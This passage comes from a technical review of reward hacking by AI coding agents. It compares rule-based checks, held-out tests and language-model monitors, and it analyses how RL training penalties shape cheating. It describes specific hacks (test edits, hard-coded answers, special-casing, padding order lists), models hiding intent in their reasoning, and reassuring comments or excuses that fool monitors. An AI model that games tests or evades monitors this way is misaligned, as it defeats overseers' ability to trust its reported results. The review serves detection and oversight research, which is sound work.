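The unfamiliar exploit was padding the list with extra orders, which no rule or prompt mentioned. Kezendirane scripted five examples, then 25 more for a replication. Gemini flagged none of them under either prompt, and the rules flagged none of the 25 in the replication. In the replication, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the extra work, but Gemini treated the runs as incomplete work and didn't connect the extra orders with the higher score. In another of Kezendirane's studies, a smaller Llama agent attempted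 the exploit without being scripted to in nine of 288 submitted runs, though it raised the score in only one.

The 8B monitor seemed to do much better. With the narrow prompt and only the log, it flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But all 25 of its explanations described the agent as removing required orders, when the agent had added extra ones. The monitor seems to have detected a change to the list but mistaken additions for removals. A reviewer who checked the explanation would find no removed orders and might dismiss a correct flag.

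The small monitor did worse when it was also given the list of changes. It still flagged every padded run, but it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest ones. In the study with the smaller agent, it flagged 39 of 113 honest successes under the narrow prompt. Its catches in the padded runs are therefore weak evidence that small monitors can find new exploits.

A broader rule that protected the list of orders could have caught the padding, because it would flag any addition or removal, whatever the effect on the score. Like the broad protection recommended in section 3, this rule would cause false alarms on tasks where the agent sometimes has to correct the list.

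### Edited tests, held-out tests and judges

*EvilGenie* compares detection methods on more ordinary programming work. Three commercial coding agents tried 154 contest problems in workspaces that contained the test script and most of the test cases. The researchers flagged any edit to the test files, ran held-out tests, and had language models judge each final solution. They reviewed by hand every case that any method flagged as a possible hack.

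For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the published results allow a comparison on the same 308 submissions:

| Detector | Hacks caught | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test-edit detection | 0 of 11 | 0 |
| Held-out tests | 6 of 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 of 11 | 3 |

*EvilGenie* reports 12 hacks, but its breakdown by agent and totals for each judge both imply 11. Seven of the hacks were on the nine problems whose tests contradict the description or reject some valid answers. The edit detector found nothing because both agents cheated only by hard-coding answers, as in Ghosh's experiments.

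Held-out tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Three of the six other submissions they flagged were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three used a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many inputs but not in general. The tests missed two hacks that passed every test and three that failed even the visible ones. In some of those failed attempts, the agent had hard-coded only a few answers.

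GPT-5 missed two hacks, both on problems with an incorrect test case. The judges read the problem and the solution but not the tests, so a solution written to satisfy a wrong test could look like an honest mistake. Giving the judges the tests might have fixed this. GPT-3.5, the oldest judge, missed six of the 11 hacks.

Only the third agent, Google's Gemini CLI, set off the edit detector, which flagged it six times. In five cases it deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth case it removed the time limit from the script before its last test run. *EvilGenie* counts this edit as reward hacking, although the solution was correct and also passed the original script. None of the six flags exposed an undeserved pass, but a judge that read only the solution could not detect the edit.

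The researchers checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged. If a hack escaped every method, it is probably missing from the 11 hacks they counted, and the recall figures are too high. The judge's 82% recall is also imprecise because the sample is so small. Missing two of 11 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 50% to 98%.

### Monitors on long tool-use transcripts

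Cheating is harder for monitors to catch in longer tasks than in short contest problems. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as monitors, both caught 86–89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench contest problems. On SWE-bench, where one task can involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some agents persuaded the monitor that code written to fit an incorrect test was there for "backward compatibility", meaning support for older versions of the software.

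Monitors scored even lower on TRACE, a collection of 517 coding conversations from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). The conversations average 26 turns, and just over half contain a hack. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read them one at a time and 63% when it compared several.

These percentages are macro F1 scores, not recall, although Deshpande and colleagues call them a "detection rate". F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right, and macro F1 averages it over the hacked and honest classes. Random guessing would score about 50% on this collection. A monitor with no false positives would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, so GPT-5.2 probably labeled most conversations honest. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false positives but missed most of the hacks.

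The monitors often cleared an agent because the user had accepted its work or the agent had been open about what it did. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. Verdicts from the same model agreed in about 90% of cases across three runs. Ghosh's judge was much more consistent, with almost perfect agreement between its two passes, perhaps because the cheats were so obvious.

TRACE can't show how well rules would have detected its hacks, because it contains no real file changes or system calls for a rule to inspect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and simulated the tool use, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and people then checked the conversations.

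Other monitors did better on TRACE with a different prompt. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined TRACE with five other datasets, including METR's MALT, and tested six mostly small or inexpensive models on 5,021 responses. The two best models with complete results, Qwen 3.5 Flash and a preview of Kezendirane's Gemini monitor, classified about 93% of responses correctly, with false-positive rates of 3.5% and 2.2% respectively. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of honest responses.

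On TRACE and MALT, which contain multi-turn tool use, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7–15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 25–28 points lower. Quan and colleagues don't attribute this to transcript length alone, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and types of hack. They left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), which removed 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts. The results therefore don't cover the longest runs, whose review an evaluator would most like to automate.

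Even so, the four models were right 76–83% of the time on the two datasets together, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's poor score on TRACE. The metrics differ, but the prompts probably matter more, so a monitor's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing its prompt. Quan and colleagues gave their monitors examples of reward hacking, such as tampering with tests, whereas Deshpande and colleagues withheld their list of hack types to avoid influencing the result.

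In one category, the four strongest monitors were nearly as accurate as a rule, correctly classifying 98–100% of 334 examples in which an agent might have tampered with its reward code. The labels came from a text search for a particular check in the test file. If the check was missing, the agent had tampered. The same search would classify every example correctly and cost almost nothing to run.

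### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of cheating. Suppose that rules catch all test edits and that R7 catches 45% of everything else. If a share `t` of the cheats are test edits, the rules' recall is

```
recall = t + 0.45 × (1 − t)
```

Among Ghosh's agents, `t` was effectively zero and recall was about 45%. But Zhong and colleagues found that on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing tests more than 79% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a recall of about 88%, compared with the 42–65% of cheats that the monitors caught on SWE-bench tasks. The same rules could therefore catch fewer cheats than a monitor on one benchmark and more on another. The 88% is a rough estimate, because R7 might do worse on larger programs and the monitors' figures cover other models too.

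The mix of cheating methods also depends on the agent. On those tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats: editing tests, special-casing, overriding comparisons, and counting calls so that the same input gave different answers. An evaluator who tuned the rules on Claude's cheats would overestimate how well they work on GPT-5's.

Rules also look better when their author knows the exploit. Kezendirane's rules were perfect on two defined exploits and useless on padding. Monitors have a similar weakness. Quan and colleagues trained a small monitor on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Training improved its AUC on five of the six held-out datasets but reduced it by 0.14 on the other. A monitor can recognise some unfamiliar hacks, as Ghosh's judge did without a list of special cases, but evaluators have to test this for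 each kind of exploit.

A monitor's performance also depends on the evidence it sees, although more evidence isn't always better. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record. In Kezendirane's experiment, adding a list of changes to the log reduced Gemini's catches from 11 to nine and its false alarms from three to one under the broad prompt. Quan and colleagues found that removing the agent's reasoning from transcripts helped a small Qwen model but hurt a stronger one. An evaluator should therefore choose the monitor and the format of its evidence together.

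Combining the two methods helps only if each catches something the other misses. This happened in Ghosh's 40-run pilot, where the judge found the special case and the counter found the network attempt. In the main comparison, the judge caught every cheat, so adding the rules could only add false positives. If the judge's two flags for package installation were among the rules' five network flags, the two methods together flagged eight honest runs. At a 1% cheating rate, adding the rules would then lower the share of flags that are correct from 29% to 20%.

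## What happens when detection feeds back into training

A flag from the comparisons in the last section may void a score, but it doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer can use the flag to lower the reward, hoping that the model will stop cheating. Training then strengthens whatever behavior avoids the flag, which may be honest work or a hack that the detector misses.

### When hacking still pays

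Suppose that an unnoticed hack earns `R_hack`, while a flagged one loses this reward and costs a penalty `P`. The detector flags the hack with probability `d`, and an honest attempt earns `R_honest` on average, counting failures. Hacking still pays if

```
R_hack × (1 − d) − P × d > R_honest
```

In a hard version of the merge() task where a pass earns 1 and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, `R_honest` is 0.3. The penalty is 1. If there were only one kind of hack, a detector that caught it more than 35% of the time would make honest work the better choice.

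But a rule can have a different `d` for each kind of hack. Comparing digests always catches an edit to test_solution.py and never catches a special case:

| Hack | `d` | Expected reward | Better than honest work (0.3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the test file | 1 | 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 | No |
| Special-casing | 0 | 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 | Yes |

If 90% of the model's hacks are test edits when training starts, the rule has 90% recall. Putting this average into the formula gives −0.8, which suggests that training will discourage hacking. But the model is rewarded for each attempt separately, so test edits become rarer, special-casing becomes more common, and recall falls towards zero. A larger penalty won't help because it never applies to special-casing. The switch may take a while if the model rarely tries special-casing at first, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

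If a monitor instead misses a random 10% of each kind, both kinds earn −0.8 on average and become rarer. The rule has the same recall as this monitor before training, but training with the rule makes special-casing more common.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors with random errors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems in an environment where it could redefine the function that runs the tests. They had the true label of every attempt, so they simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping some labels at random. The 70% and 90% versions suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit.

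With the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues estimate an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. These figures fit a reward of 3.5 for code that compiles and passes, with 3 deducted for a flag:

```
hacking:  3.5 − 0.9 × 3              = 0.8
honest:   0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3   = 1.25
```

The line for honest work assumes that all attempts compile, 35% pass and the monitor wrongly flags 10%. On the same assumptions, honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time. At 70% accuracy, hacking would earn a reward of 1.4 and honest work 0.65. The real monitors therefore failed to beat a monitor under which hacking would still earn more than honest work.

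### When honest attempts fail

`R_honest` also differs between problems, which matters because many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

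Suppose seven honest attempts fail and earn 0, while one hack earns 1. The hack's advantage is about 2.6. If a penalty cuts its reward to 0.1, its advantage is still about 2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. If the penalty cuts its reward to 0, all eight attempts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Training discourages the hack only if its reward is below 0.

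*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this arithmetic. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming-contest problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. From the reward they subtracted a detector's score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight. The detector, also called HackTrace, takes as input numbers that the model computes internally while writing code.

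| Weight of the penalty | Reward for a passing hack with a score of 1 | Cheating as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | 2–3% |
| 10 | −9 | 1–5% |

The rows cover several training set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the drop between weights of 0.5 and 2 is large. At a weight of 1, where a detected hack scores about the same as an honest failure, the outcome depended on the detector. In longer training, cheating fell to zero under HackTrace but made up 51% of passes under a rival detector, which questioned the model about its honesty and read its internal state.

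The strong penalties also raised the share of attempts that passed the visible tests and that a language model judged honest, from 5–8% to 27–32%. Only 16–17% of all attempts were judged honest and also passed the hidden tests, so more than a third of the passes judged honest were wrong. Some may have been honest attempts with a bug that the visible tests missed, and others may have been hacks that the judge missed.

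Strong penalties can also backfire. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers when a penalty proportional to the monitor's score had twice the weight of a correct answer. The weakest penalties didn't suppress hacking at all. The model was penalized occasionally but had no need to evade the monitor.

A developer can also make honest solutions earn reward more often. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels and often saw reward hacking in small ones. They explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, its hacks may be the only attempts with a positive reward, so training strengthens them disproportionately. One of their remedies was to start from a more capable model. Wong and colleagues kept the same model and added easier problems, which reduced the share of unmonitored runs that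 ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. When hacking did emerge, it started about 70 steps later on average.

### How models learned to evade monitors

In the best-known early result, published in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read the reasoning of another that was working on coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that using such a monitor in the reward to penalise "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent, which damaged the evidence the monitor relied on.

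Later work suggests that this problem is broader. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warn that other training methods and further scaling may make written reasoning less useful. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalizing outputs alone can also obscure the reasoning. The forced-pass experiments in section 4 are consistent with this, since several models concealed the trick in their reasoning even though the reward depended only on the ordinary grader.

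OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some evidence on the other side. It treats models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, presumably because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide a plan there. But training may still produce concealment that a model couldn't manage on request.

Wong and colleagues trained their model to answer without written reasoning. On the test-overwriting task, they compared two real monitors, a language-model judge and a probe. The judge read the model's output and had a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. Most runs still ended in hacking, whichever monitor's penalty was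 used. Compared with before training, the model solved only slightly more problems after training with the judge and slightly fewer after training with the probe.

In all the probe runs, the model first adopted hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. Its internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score only after hacking had become dominant. A developer who examined only the finished model would see both changes together and might blame the shift for the initial failure. A deterministic rule can also miss some hacks from the start, but the model can't evade a rule that reads files or system calls by changing its internal activity, because that doesn't alter those records.

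Hacked solutions included reassuring text more often when the judge was monitoring. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without monitoring and 29% with it, while labelled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. These features may explain little of the evasion, because their correlations with the judge's accuracy were only about −0.03. A large sample can establish a link that weak, but each feature alone would explain about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy.

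The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. On three of the runs, the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models fell by 30–34%. All four had scored about equally well before training. More capable judges held up better as training penalties, but Wong and colleagues tested too few to be confident of this. Letting a judge reason before answering helped one model and hurt another.

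A probe trained on hacks from this environment did better than the ordinary probe, keeping hacking low in new runs. But the model's internal activity still shifted away from it about as much as with the ordinary probe. A detector can therefore be losing accuracy even when the hacking rate is low.

These results come from one small model and one deliberate loophole. A larger model might evade a monitor in subtler ways, and a production environment would have more loopholes. Wong and colleagues did show that better design helps. On a separate biography-writing task, combining a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems reduced fabricated detail by 86 percentage points, whereas the original judge had made no difference.

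### Fixed rules in the reward

Baronio and colleagues put rules directly into the reward. Their model had to replace a PyTorch program with its own GPU kernel, and a correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. A kernel that just called PyTorch matched its speed and earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while a genuine, correct kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed earned only 0.8.

The rules gave zero reward to code containing any of these:

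- PyTorch's ready-made operators, which would do the work for the model
- `try` or `except`, which had allowed a broken kernel to fall back on PyTorch
- `pass`, which had allowed an empty class to inherit the reference solution

All of these have legitimate uses, and the last two bans would be hard to defend in an evaluation. They do less harm in training because the model can learn to write kernels without these words. The exact scope of the PyTorch ban is unclear. The appendix describes a ban on any instance of torch.nn, but the published solutions use parts of it, so the implemented rule was presumably narrower.

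After training, the share of problems with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, so the rules evidently allowed honest improvement, though there is no count of the hacks the rules missed. Baronio and colleagues had to tighten the rules at least once, because even the stronger model wrote custom code for the easy operations and used PyTorch for the compute-heavy ones.

A list of forbidden words can't establish that the model's own kernel does anything. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) uses a more structural check. A program parses the submitted code and lists the GPU kernels it defines. Starting from the class that the grader will call, it collects every name mentioned there, then every name in the definitions of those names, and so on until it finds no new ones. If none of the kernels is among the collected names, the reward is zero.

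This rule catches a kernel that the model defined but never used. A kernel's name can appear in code that never runs, so the rule does not guarantee that the kernel is launched, although Tehrani and colleagues say it does. One of the six observed hacks they list is a kernel in a branch that the program never reaches, and the analysis would accept it. It would also accept kernels that only copy their input, add zero or produce a result that the program throws away. A runtime check could catch some of these. The profiler rule in *CANN Bench*, for example, gives no credit for speed unless the submitted kernel runs.

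Tehrani and colleagues instead pass any code that survives the analysis to GPT-5 as a judge. The prompt describes the known hacks and includes a label for unknown ones, so the judge can flag tricks that no rule covers. GPT-5 was also the model being trained, so the two could share blind spots. The trained model wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of test problems, up from 43.7%, but there are no separate results for the rule and the judge, so each one's contribution is unknown.

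### Features that a hack can do without

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly which fixed checks survive training, using several simple classifiers as penalties. Each classifier learned its weights from labelled examples, but once trained it always gives the same files the same score, as a rule does.

| What the classifier measured | Result when used as a penalty |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of words and symbols | Cheating returned to 46% of passes by step 240 |
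| Seven features of values copied from the tests | 10.5% cheating after 120 steps |
| The same seven plus 15 features of code structure | 1.2% cheating, with no evasion in 240 steps |

The word-based classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Guessing gives 0.5, so by the end the classifier usually rated hacks as less suspicious than honest solutions. The new hacks contained almost no comments, and the classifier gave 339 of the 344 a score below 0.5. HackTrace's own detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the new hacks despite their changed wording.

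A detector is easy to evade if it relies on features that the hack doesn't need. Comments don't affect whether a hack works, so the model can drop them. Editing a test always changes the file, so a check against a properly stored digest will catch the edit. To avoid that check, the model has to give up the edit or find a different hack. For the same reason, rules about events and effects should survive training better than rules about wording, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

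The 15 structural features also show the limits of fixed coverage. Outside training, their AUC was 0.99 when the agent could edit the tests and 0.50 when the tests were read-only and it had to hard-code answers instead. If training had pushed the model from test edits to hard-coding, those features alone would have done no better than chance. Adding the seven features of copied values raised the AUC for hard-coding to 0.97.

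A persuasive comment can't change the result of a rule that ignores comments, so the reassuring text that accompanied hacks in the study by Wong and colleagues would not have helped them pass a digest check. A language-model monitor has wider coverage, as section 7 showed, but the model in training writes much of what the monitor reads. When both are used, as in the study by Tehrani and colleagues, the model has to find a hack that no rule covers and that the monitor accepts. That should be harder than evading either one alone, but attackers were still finding new exploits in the hardened kernel graders in section 5 after 14 rounds.

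### Repair the grader or punish the agent?

A developer who discovers a hack can often change the grader so that the hack no longer works. This reduces `R_hack` to zero for that mechanism, so the hack can't earn more on average than honest work that sometimes succeeds, whatever the values of `d` and `P`. Honest runs face no risk of a false penalty, and the model gains nothing by hiding the attempt.

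Baronio and colleagues fixed the KernelBench flaw from section 5 this way. The flaw let a kernel pass by reusing leftover memory, so they ran the model's kernel before the reference program, when there was no answer in memory to reuse. A detection rule would have had to recognise every way of reusing that memory. Wong and colleagues also conclude that monitoring can't replace careful environment design.

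The main objection to silent repair is that it discards evidence of intent. The score doesn't reveal an edit that the grader undoes (section 1), yet the attempt may be the best warning that the agent will tamper with something the developer hasn't repaired. Jiang and colleagues argue that training should discourage failed attempts too. They found that detectors trained only on successful exploits recognised attempts poorly when the agent could edit the tests, with AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.95 or higher for detectors trained on all attempts.

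*FrogNano* records separately whether a hack was present and whether it could have been effective. If the agent weakens a test that the grader will overwrite, the hack is present but ineffective. If it weakens an existing test that the grader will leave in place, the hack counts as potentially effective. An edit doesn't count as weakening if the correct fix would also make the new assertion true. Changing a wrong expected value for merge() to [(1,5)] would therefore be an honest correction.

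*FrogNano* used these categories to analyse finished runs on SWE-bench Verified, not to set the training reward. Rules first searched the commands and edits for suspicious activity, and language models then judged the runs that the rules flagged. The appendix reports that the rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs and the judges upheld 31 of those flags (5.7%). That rate is acceptable for choosing runs to review, but a training penalty based on the same rules would have punished about 17 runs wrongly for every one it punished correctly. Most of the false alarms came from normal work such as reading old commits or adding tests.

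*FrogNano* also offers some evidence about what happens when hacking attempts earn neither a reward nor a penalty. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, the solve rate rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed hacking attempts stayed at about 2–3%. This is only a rough indication, because there was no comparison run with a penalty and the report gives several slightly different rates.

In an example in the appendix, the agent downloaded the published fix and submitted essentially the same code, and the run passed. The judge recorded this as a confirmed, effective hack. Overwriting the test files could not have prevented the hack, because the agent got its answer over the network. The example contradicts the main text's claim that the harness and infrastructure blocked every hack, so that none led to a solved task.

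A developer can combine repair with detection by restoring the files and keeping the original edit in a host record. The developer must then decide whether that record should affect the reward. Punishing confirmed attempts might reduce them, but it also penalises legitimate edits that the detector wrongly flags and gives the model an incentive to try less visible tampering. Wong and colleagues tried the milder option of dropping flagged attempts from training. Dropping those flagged by the probe stopped the model's internal activity from shifting away from the probe, but hacks that the probe had never recognised still spread. Dropping those flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

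Whichever option a developer chooses, it makes sense to keep at least one detector out of the reward, preferably one that works differently from the others, so that it can reveal when the model evades them. HackTrace's internal-state detector exposed the failure of the word-based classifier, but the unused judges in the study by Wong and colleagues had much the same weaknesses as the judge the model had learned to evade.
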